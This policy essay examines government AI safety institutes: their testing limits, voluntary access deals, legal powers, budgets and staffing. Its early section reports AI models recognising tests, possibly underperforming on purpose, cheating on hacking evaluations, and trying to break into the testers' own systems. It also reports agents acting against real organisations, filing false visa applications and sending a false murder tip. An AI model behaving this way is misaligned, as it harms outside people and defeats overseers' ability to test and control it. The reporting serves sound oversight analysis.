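Testers have limited time before a release. In 2024, AISI planned to start with automated tests, which took one or two weeks including checks and reporting. If a result was worrying, it would spend another week or two on more careful work and then, if necessary, several weeks working with outside experts or human volunteers. If a company allows only brief access, testers may therefore have time for only the quickest and least reliable tests. Both institutes expected that they had missed some ways of improving Sonnet's performance and getting round its safeguards, and that users would find them.

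Test scores also depend on how much money and computing power testers use, so a low score may just mean that the tester stopped too early. In the 2024 tests, the institutes spent far less on running a model than paying a person to do the same task would have cost. AISI reported in 2026 that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, and that the limit even affects how fast AI appears to be improving.

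### Models that recognise a test or cheat

A test is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. In late 2025 the British institute built simulated coding jobs to test whether models would sabotage safety research. When it asked four models from Anthropic and OpenAI to distinguish these simulations from records of real work, the models did little better than chance. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in most of the institute's runs. The two results measure different things, since a model can suspect a test without being able to distinguish simulations from real work, but they suggest that convincing tests are getting harder to build.

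A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the trends report, says that models could do this when told to, but that the institute had not seen one do it spontaneously by December 2025.

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all its hacking evaluations. In one, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model responded by running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system, which set off a security alert.

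A more serious incident began on 25 July, during a test that used three simulated networks. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and had switched off some safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reported that in 10 of 122 runs an agent acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute explained that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test had started, and contained the activity within about an hour.

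The incident changed how the tests work. OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on internet access, monitoring and weakened safeguards, and by October the institute had strengthened the security of its test systems. The institute also based a new test on the incident, and found in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But a test that isolates an agent from the internet cannot show everything the agent could do with access.

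### Results that stay secret

Outsiders can judge only published findings. The British institute withheld its biology results in both joint tests of 2024, and the American institute largely stopped reporting on American frontier models in 2026. The companies do not always publish the institutes' findings either. OpenAI mentioned in its safety report on o1 that the two institutes had tested the model, but left out what they had found.

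Some of this secrecy is necessary, but it distorts the public record. The published biology scores for Sonnet and o1 come from general research questions, and the American testers deliberately left direct questions about biological weapons out of their tests of Sonnet. The public therefore has mainly indirect evidence about the danger that governments most often give as a reason for having these institutes.

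## Can an institute do its job without legal powers?

The British and American institutes have tested dozens of AI models, some before release, without a legal right to access any of them. Companies have fixed weaknesses that the testers found, so an institute can do useful work without legal powers. But access came slowly in 2024 and stopped for a time in 2026, when the British institute could do little except ask for it back. The EU AI Office is the only member of the international network that can order a developer to give its testers access to a frontier model.

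### What a company agrees to

A voluntary agreement is usually a memorandum of understanding, which records what two parties intend to do but contains little that either can enforce in court. The American institute signed its first two in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as a basis for formal collaboration on research, testing and evaluation. The institute would receive major new models before and after their release and advise the companies on how to make the models safer.

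Such an agreement leaves many decisions to the company:

| Question | What testers typically get | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Major new models | What counts as major, and whether testers see an early or a finished version |
| How early? | Some time before release | The release date, and so the time left for repairs |
| For how long? | A limited period | When access ends |
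| How deep? | Prompts and answers, sometimes with safeguards weakened | Whether to open the model's inner workings, its training data or records of its use inside the company |
| Who may publish? | Freedom to advise the company and their own government | What to treat as confidential, and what to put in its own safety report |

These decisions affect what a test can find, as when OpenAI supplied a faulty early version of o1 in 2024. A company that controls the release date can also go ahead on schedule despite a worrying result, and the testers can only try to persuade it otherwise or warn a minister.

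Cooperation can also go further than a law would require. A law might make a developer provide a model for testing, but it would be unlikely to make engineers spend months exchanging prototypes with government testers, as OpenAI's did in 2025.

### From Bletchley to the American agreements

At Bletchley in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should test their models before release, but the details had not been settled. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies were pressing the British institute to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take and what would happen with the results. The government expected companies to act before launch on any risks the institute found, but could not force them to.

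In April, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have allowed the institute anything close to testing before release. Anthropic had released new models in March without such testing, which its co-founder Jack Clark called a nice idea but "very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different body in each country and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

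The delay was partly due to reluctance and partly due to a practical problem. Nobody had yet worked out how to give a government access to an unreleased model without risking a leak or holding up its release, and in early 2024 the institute was still building its tests. The delay did not last, and in June Anthropic let the British institute test the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

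In May 2026 NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the American institute's partners to five. It had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to match the commerce secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI Action Plan. Because the agreements are voluntary, the Commerce Department could change its terms with the companies to suit a new administration without asking Congress, and a company could ask for new terms just as easily.

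Anthropic renegotiated its agreement despite a conflict with another part of the government. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the company was cooperating with the Commerce Department while the Pentagon was treating it as a supply chain risk, a decision that a federal judge called "Orwellian". Anthropic evidently still thought the testing was worthwhile. But a company's willingness to share a model with one part of a government can depend on how another part treats the company, which the institute can't influence.

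### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that spread voluntary testing across several agencies. He had scrapped an earlier version in May, after weeks of conflict in the White House over how strictly to regulate AI. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, that draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The final text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the agencies 60 days to set up a process that works as follows:

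1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified way to measure how well models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The NSA's director decides.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

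Every step is optional for the developer. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered three days would comply. The threshold also concerns only hacking, so a model could be very good at designing pathogens and still fall outside the process. The order does not name the American institute, and it mentions NIST's director only as the official through whom the agencies consult the commerce secretary.

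Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a compulsory licence or approval for new models. But the order did not rule out compulsion, because it left intact any authority that agencies already had under other laws. Two weeks later, Koopman (2026) reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* that White House officials saw "zero chance" of exempting Britain from restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models. The US government had for a time barred the company from releasing them to any foreign national. So Washington was willing to give a developer orders about who could use a model, but not about testing it.

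Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected to how much the order still allowed companies to release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepted the voluntary approach but objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. The order also gave no public criteria for which businesses qualify as trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model could be worth a lot to them.

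The White House announced on 3 August that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House disclosed neither the document nor the measures used in the tests. The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would begin to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House to clear up the confusion. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. They had good reason to be, because a company can hardly prepare for a test if only its larger competitors have been told about it.

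Late that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The hacking tests themselves may need to stay secret, but it is harder to see why the companies' basic commitments should. Unless these are published, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has an arrangement at all, or whether it has kept its side.

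The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September did not fill this gap. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes checks by the companies' own staff, outside auditors and boards, but none by government testers. Vice-President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

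Ten days later, the administration wanted something firmer. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 false visa applications during testing, and police in Philadelphia had received a false murder tip from an Anthropic model. The leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force announced that companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. Companies may well comply, since the federal government is a large customer and can put pressure on them in other ways. But the demand relies on that pressure, not on a law that defines an incident, sets a deadline or gives companies the right to appeal.

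### American models and British testers

The British institute depends on foreign companies, and in September 2026 the American government intervened. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reported the next day that Washington officially wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with allies. A senior official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

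This arrangement makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software is dangerous to a government that lacks it, and each extra tester is another place it could leak from. But the arrangement made the British institute's timetable depend on how fast American agencies worked, and their process was secret.

Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The company said the model was available only to certain American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in September, though he said relations with all the frontier developers remained strong. His staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that a British official had confirmed Politico's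 account to Bloomberg. Trump and Burnham had met at the United Nations two days before the story appeared.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies had commented by then. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report.

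Britain's experience suggests that voluntary cooperation can fail even when companies are willing. Anthropic and OpenAI had worked closely with the institute for two years, and de Zoete described no quarrel with either. They held back, or might have had to, because a more important government, the United States, asked them to. The quick reversal suggests that diplomacy can restore cooperation, but Washington could change the terms again with another request.

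### What the EU AI Office can compel

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, powers that no other member of the network has. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is one of these. Their developers must notify the Commission, test the models, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

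The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. With enforcement now possible, the AI Office can take these steps:

- It can demand documents and information from a developer.
- If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can insist on access through the programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.
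- It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit would be €1.2 billion.

A developer can therefore be fined for refusing access, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The possibility of a fine affects discussions with the company even before anyone imposes one.

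But these powers have limits. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, and it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It also largely fails to cover models that a company uses only internally. If Anthropic offers a new model only to American organisations, as it did with Mythos 5.1, the AI Office has no obvious right to see it either. The office also appears to be short of staff, and it can make little use of its right to evaluate models without people who can do the evaluations.

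Even in Europe, part of the system is voluntary. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers may sign to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The law still binds those who did not sign, but the office has to work out with each of them what compliance means. As of December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, so nobody yet knows how often it will use them, particularly against American companies that Trump is inclined to defend.

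### Britain's promised bill

Labour promised in its June 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. After winning the election, it said in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, that it would seek to establish suitable requirements, but it did not list an AI bill. In November the science secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would follow within a year. It would turn the companies' voluntary testing commitments into legal duties and make the institute more independent of ministers.

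Ministers first postponed the bill in early 2025, when the new American administration was criticising foreign rules for technology companies, and later spoke of a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. By October 2026 they were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

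The Manchester Compact that Burnham proposed on 30 November made the gap more noticeable. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), it would call for independent safety checks, which Britain has not made compulsory at home. Byrne wrote that MPs had set out many of the same principles in a report two weeks earlier. Other governments may take the proposal more seriously, and accept it more easily, once Britain has tried it.

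### The case for powers and the case against

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, made an early case for legal powers in *Safety first?*, published in May 2024. It argued that a safety institute that relies on companies' goodwill cannot choose freely what to test. It said Parliament should let the UK's AI Safety Institute and existing regulators demand models, training data and documentation, and delay or block the release of a model that appears unsafe. It suggested that Britain could make access a condition of doing business in its market of nearly 70 million people.

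The Ada Lovelace Institute also doubted that testing a model in isolation could show whether it was safe. The same model may be harmless in a translation service but dangerous when a hospital uses it to recommend drug doses. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted the AI safety institute to be part of a regulatory system in which health, finance and other regulators would test products in use. Giving legal powers to the AI safety institute alone would not create such a system.

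Opponents of new powers worry mainly about trust. Engineers tell testers about faults more openly if the testers cannot fine their employer, and a company that expects a legal dispute will send lawyers to meetings. The exchanges over OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 are good evidence of what informal cooperation can achieve. But legal powers do not rule out trust. Bank supervisors can impose severe penalties and still learn a great deal from informal conversations, partly because bankers know the supervisors could demand the information anyway. The threat of firmer rules probably encouraged companies to cooperate at first, but it also weakens each year that no rules follow.

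A better argument against legislation is that it is slow. Britain set up a working institute in months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for frontier models until more than five years later. In that time, developers went from little-known chatbots to agents that hack real companies. A law that specifies tests or thresholds could easily be out of date by the time it takes effect. This is less of a problem for a law that gives an agency general powers to ask questions and examine models, and leaves technical details to guidance.

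A smaller country that made inspections compulsory might also lose access to the best models altogether. A developer could release them in Britain later, or not at all, to avoid an inspection. Nobody has tested how likely this is. Giving up customers in a rich country is expensive for an established company, but the Mythos 5.1 case shows that developers already launch some models in America first for other reasons.

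The record supports the two sides on different points. In early 2024, companies were selling models in Britain but were slow to give the institute access to new ones, and a legal duty would probably have made them act faster. Such a duty would have done much less in September 2026. A British law could not easily have covered a model that Anthropic was not offering in Britain, and it would have left the company facing conflicting orders from two governments. American law matters most for access to American models, and neither party in Congress has managed to pass even a bill to establish the American institute in law.

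The case for a power to demand information and access is stronger than the case for a power to approve every release. A licensing system would need agreed standards for what is safe, and the institutes still lack reliable ones. An agency needs much less certainty to demand information. It could require developers to report serious incidents and to disclose how they use their most capable models before releasing them, a concern the British institute raised in its November letter. Companies under competitive pressure have little reason to volunteer such details.

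## How much technical capacity does a government need?

A government that wants to judge AI for itself needs technical capacity: specialists, computing power, secure facilities and access to models. A legal right to information is of little use to an agency whose staff cannot tell whether a company's answer is complete. How much capacity a government needs depends on what it wants to do. By the estimate below, the American institute's $10 million a year pays for about 21 specialists and ten thorough tests, too few even for the five companies that have agreed to share their models with it.

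### Five tasks

| Task | People | Computing power | Secure facilities | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the technology | A few researchers who read widely and rerun public tests | Low | Hardly any | Published papers and public models |
| Test models before release | Specialists in hacking, biology, chemistry and AI agents, with software engineers | High | Isolated computers, and classified rooms for work on weapons | The unreleased model, preferably also without its safeguards |
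| Set standards | Measurement scientists and negotiators | Low to medium | Hardly any | Companies' experience with draft methods |
| Advise in a crisis | Experts on call who already know the models | Medium, at short notice | Secure communications | The model involved and its records, within hours |
| Check companies' claims | Auditors, statisticians and engineers | Medium, to repeat selected tests | Sometimes a room inside the company | Internal test results and records of use |

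Testing before release needs the most resources. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, but testers have to run it many times. The British institute gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten attempts at each of 47 hacking challenges, which meant 470 runs in a single subject. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that has not passed, would require NIST and the Energy Department to work out how much computing power tests need and look for ways to use less. The two agencies could also use classified test facilities at the national laboratories. Borrowing a facility is much cheaper than building one, but the institute would have to wait its turn.

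A government must hire the experts it needs for a crisis before the crisis starts. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one expert on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, or about five with holidays and illness. Round-the-clock coverage of hacking, biology and loss of control would therefore take 15 people. A small institute can only ask its staff to be on call.

Governments trying to check companies' claims today mainly lack access. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would change that by requiring developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The institute's director would have to review every report, so a legal power of this kind would give the institute more work as well as more information.

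The same person can often do several of these tasks, since someone who has tested a model is also the best person to ask when it misbehaves. But the institutes also have other work. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the American institute, two of which were about spreading American AI at home and abroad.

### What $10 million buys

The following estimate uses round numbers, and a reader who doubts one of them can replace it.

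- One specialist costs $470,000 a year. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the White House asked for an extra $16.053 million for the institute in 2027 and for 34 new AI posts, which comes to about $470,000 per post. A plausible breakdown is $210,000 for salary, $70,000 for benefits, $90,000 for offices, security and support staff, and $100,000 for computing.
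- Half of the specialists test models, and the others work on the remaining tasks.
- A thorough test takes six people eight weeks, or 48 weeks of work. Two people cover hacking, two cover biology and chemistry, and two cover safeguards and the model's behaviour as an agent. Eight weeks is about as long as the British institute's 2024 plan allowed when early results were worrying.
- Each person works 44 weeks a year.

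With $10 million, the institute can pay for 21 specialists, of whom 10 or 11 are testers. Together, the testers can work about 468 weeks a year, enough for almost ten thorough tests. The other rows use the same method. The British figure comes from ABC News, which put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one.

| Annual budget | Specialists | Testers | Thorough tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
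| $10 million (American institute now) | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| $27 million (White House request for 2027) | 57 | 29 | 26 |
| $80 million (British institute, roughly) | 170 | 85 | 78 |
| $100 million (Obernolte's suggestion) | 213 | 106 | 98 |

A million dollars therefore pays for about one thorough test and a share of the institute's other work. If the five companies each release four important models a year and the institute also tests five Chinese ones, it has 25 models to test. Its current budget covers two-fifths of them, and the budget the White House requested would cover all of them.

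No country has 98 frontier releases a year to test, so the case for $100 million is that the institute could test each model more deeply. With twice as many people working twice as long on each model, it could still test about 24 a year. The extra time would allow for studies with human volunteers and for examining how companies use a model internally.

The estimate is rough, but the British row is close to reality. Japan's government has put the British institute's staff at about 200, and more than 100 of them are technical. Lower British salaries allow the budget to cover more staff, but some of the money goes to research grants. The American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, far more than this method predicts, so many of them were probably much narrower than the test described here.

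An annual average also understates the staff needed in busy months. Eleven testers make up one full team and most of a second. If three companies plan releases in the same two months, one of them has to wait or accept a shorter test, and a company with a voluntary agreement is unlikely to wait.

### The proposals of 2026

In the United States, Congress funds agencies in two steps. An authorisation allows an agency to do something and usually specifies a sum, but the agency cannot spend anything until a separate appropriation provides the money. The institute has had appropriations without an authorisation of its own. For 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, it got "up to $10,000,000", a maximum that it is not guaranteed to receive.

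Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has advanced further than any other proposal. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June by 29 votes to none. The bill would write the institute into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The institute would test models under voluntary agreements and could send its assessments directly to the National Security Council, but it would have no regulatory power.

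Obernolte had proposed amendments to raise the sum to $100 million and to let the institute hire as many technical experts as it needed, but he withdrew both. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported his explanation that nobody could yet know exactly how much the institute required. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but did not want the sum to endanger the bill. At the same meeting, the committee kept the institute's proposed budget the same but expanded its duties to include work on standards for AI agents, on understanding how models reach their answers, and on AI that does AI research.

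Another House bill, Democrat Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), would authorise only the existing $10 million, and only for 2027. Todd Young, Maria Cantwell and two colleagues introduced the Senate bill, *S. 3952* (2026), in February.

| Proposal | Money for the institute | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, February | No sum in the section that establishes it | Part of the law that governs NIST; no new enforcement power |
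| Lieu's bill, April | $10 million, 2027 only | Ends after six years; companies need not share data |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees from large developers | Ends after three years; the institute licenses auditors and receives incident reports |
| Obernolte's bill, June | $20 million a year for six years | Ends after five years; voluntary agreements only |

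Obernolte and Trahan's draft is the most generous and the most demanding. It assigns the director 27 kinds of work, from testing foreign models to listing occupations that need more training and studying how AI could help the government combat fraud. The attorney general could sue developers that broke the reporting rules for penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. With so many duties, an institute could spend $100 million and still have too few testers.

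The White House made its own request in April. The House Science Committee's figures put the institute's total for 2027 at $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put it at $28 million, apparently because it counted about $1 million of routine adjustments to NIST's AI budget. About $5 million of the increase was partly for publishing evaluations of frontier models. Two months after the request, there were reports that the institute had to stop publishing them.

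The same request would reduce NIST's total budget from $1,847 million to $854 million. Much of that cut comes from one-off projects that members of Congress had added, but the cut is still 28% without them. The institute would grow, but it relies on NIST's laboratories and administrators, and NIST as a whole would shrink.

On 22 July, a day after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources". Kratsios did not name a sum, but Obernolte told him that the institute would probably need close to $100 million a year "when the dust settles", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The same day, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac,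 2026) reported a pledge 500 times the institute's budget, so the government can evidently find money for AI when the purpose is scientific progress.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, funding for 2027 was still unsettled and a temporary measure was due to expire on 11 December.

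### Finding the people

Money helps only if the institute can hire. Kratsios told the committee that government struggles to recruit in general, and even more to recruit people who can test AI models, because such people could easily earn more at a company.

The ordinary American civil service pay scale stops just below $200,000. Obernolte's bill would let the commerce secretary pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice-president's official salary, which is about $290,000. NIST already has a similar but temporary power to hire 15 experts. Lieu would extend it by two years, and Obernolte and Trahan would remove the limit and the end date.

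Even the higher rate is far below what the companies offer. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Paying 21 specialists that much would cost more than $31 million a year, three times the institute's whole budget. Governments will not match such pay across a team, so they have to attract people in other ways.

Britain's experience suggests that a government can hire technical staff without matching company pay. Its institute has advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000, much of it as a special allowance on top of the civil service salary, and has still built a team of more than 100 technical staff. Exceptions to open competition also helped it hire quickly. Staff are probably also drawn by good colleagues, early access to models and work on secrets that no company can see. The American institute,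 which lost two directors in 2026, has a harder time offering these attractions.

Kratsios wants experts to come for "tours of duty", limited periods in government before they return to a company or university. Secondments are similar, except that the person keeps a job elsewhere. Both bring in recent knowledge, which matters in a field where two-year-old experience is already dated. But if a specialist stays for two years and spends the first six months getting a security clearance and learning the institute's methods, a quarter of the salary goes on preparation. A team of 21 such specialists would do the work of about 16.

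People who expect to return to a company also have a reason not to offend it. Many will own its shares, and American law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments. They can sell the shares and stay away from their former employer's models, but this can leave a small team short of testers. If four of 11 testers came from OpenAI, only seven could test its next model, barely enough for one team. Excluding everyone with industry experience would be worse, because the institute would lose most of the people who have worked on a frontier model.

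### A share of what the industry spends

A government could also set the budget as a fraction of what companies spend on AI. One-tenth of one percent of $100 billion is $100 million. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres alone, so a much smaller fraction than that would pay for an institute several times the size of the American one.

This method has the advantage that the budget grows with the industry, as do the number of models and testers' salaries. Obernolte and Trahan's draft contains a version of it, which would let the institute charge fees to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The fees could not exceed the institute's costs, so the size of the industry would determine who paid but not how much the institute spent.

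However, danger does not rise in proportion to spending. Much of the money goes on buildings and electricity, and a cheap model that anyone can download may need more testing than an expensive one that its developer keeps under control. If investment collapsed, an institute's budget tied to it would fall too, even though the existing models would be just as capable. A share of spending is useful for checking whether a budget is absurdly small, but not for working out what the budget should be.

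### What prevention is worth

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, start from the value of prevention to the people it protects. They use cost-benefit analysis, as American agencies do when they decide whether a road safety measure is worth its price. Their subject is any nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster that would kill at least five billion people. Using published estimates, they put an average American's chance of dying in one over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Their main calculation has five steps:

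1. A package of preventive measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. The package would lower the chance of such a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand.
3. A catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so this would save an average of 181,500 lives in an American population of 330 million.
4. The US transport department values a life saved at $7 million or more, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. At $7 million each, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
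5. Benefits that arrive later count for less. If all of them arrive after ten years and lose 7% of their value each year, they are still worth $646 billion, well above the cost.

With assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. They also count only American lives and leave out the benefit of preventing smaller disasters.

Most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's package is for pandemics. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion over the decade, or $1 billion a year, which would have to cover research as well as government testing. That is ten times Obernolte's figure, but they assume it as a cost and do not calculate how much AI work would be best.

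Their method can be applied to the institute alone. Funding it at $100 million a year for ten years comes to $1 billion. At their most cautious values, that spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe during the decade by about one in 650,000.

The second step is the weak point. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. That judgment is a considered guess, and nobody could measure whether an institute had an effect as small as one in 650,000, so Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's objection to basing policy on such probabilities also applies here. Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates need not be accurate, because often the risk only has to exceed some low value.

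That reply works against someone who thinks $10 million is already generous, but it helps much less in choosing between $50 million and $500 million, because almost any budget seems justified when the possible loss is billions of lives. Counting tasks works better for that choice, because a committee can check how many models were released and how many the institute tested.

### Is the budget the right thing to count?

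The American institute's budget leaves out much of what the United States spends on understanding AI. In 2026 Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including the institute's share. The NSA and the Energy Department also pay for specialists and secure facilities from their own budgets. The comparison with Britain is therefore fair for the two institutes but exaggerates the difference between the governments.

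Money does not guarantee access to models. The British institute lost access for a time in September 2026 despite its larger budget. Japan's institute got its money before it had the staff to use it. A country in either position gains little from more funding until it has the access or staff it lacks.

A small team of very good people can achieve a lot. The American institute found flaws in ChatGPT Agent with a budget of $10 million a year. A few experts can read a company's safety report, recognise a badly designed test and tell a minister what to ask. A dozen may be enough for a country without a frontier developer. A government that hosts several such companies needs more, mainly because releases and emergencies can coincide and because a team of 12 loses a lot when its two best people leave.

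AI tools may change these numbers faster than Congress changes the budget. Models can already write test tasks, run them and read the results. Suppose they let each specialist do the work of three, but the computing cost per specialist also triples, from $100,000 to $300,000. The institute's $10 million would then pay for only 15 specialists, who could do about 20 thorough tests a year instead of ten.

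The saving depends on how much the testers can trust the tools. Automated judges were sometimes too lenient in the international network's joint tests, and a model may fail to detect cheating by another model from the same developer. If people have to check most of the results by hand, much of the saving disappears. AI also speeds up the companies' own work, so an institute whose staff become three times as productive may have three times as many models to test.

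## Should this expertise sit inside government at all?

Instead of employing AI experts in a safety institute, a government can give the work to its security agencies, rely on nonprofits, require AI companies to hire licensed private inspectors, or leave testing to the companies themselves. By late 2026, most of the evidence on these options came from government institutes and one nonprofit, METR, because licensing schemes for private inspectors were still only bills, studies and pilots.

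### The case for each option

In 2024, Araujo and colleagues argued for a dedicated institute. Most effects of AI fall on particular sectors, and the agencies for health, finance or transport can deal with them. But the most advanced models change so quickly that, in their view, a government benefits from a body that concentrates on them.

The alternative within government is to use agencies that already have secure buildings and cleared staff. President Trump did this in June 2026 when he put the NSA in charge of measuring AI models' hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists wants to add independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already work for the security agencies, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

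METR, the best-known nonprofit evaluator, is funded by donations. It refuses money from AI companies and from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts large amounts of free model use. Its founder, Beth Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete with the companies for staff, because checking their safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work for them. Donations have made it possible to compete. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is seven times the American institute's annual budget, although donors may pay it over several years.

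AI companies know their own models best, pay the most and can test a model while they are still training it. But they also want to sell it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pressure on their safety teams to narrow tests or approve a model early so that it launches on time. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, but in January 2024 he called for a market in independent testing companies.

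### Regulatory markets

The most detailed plan for such a market comes from Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that the plan would regulate. They first published the idea in December 2019. The government would decide what results it wants, and private regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them. For biological weapons, it would work roughly like this:

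1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
2. A group of experts awards the licences. It asks whether an applicant's tests justify high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make biological toxins, even if they used the best known tricks against its safeguards.
3. Developers choose a licensed company, pay its fees and can switch to another.
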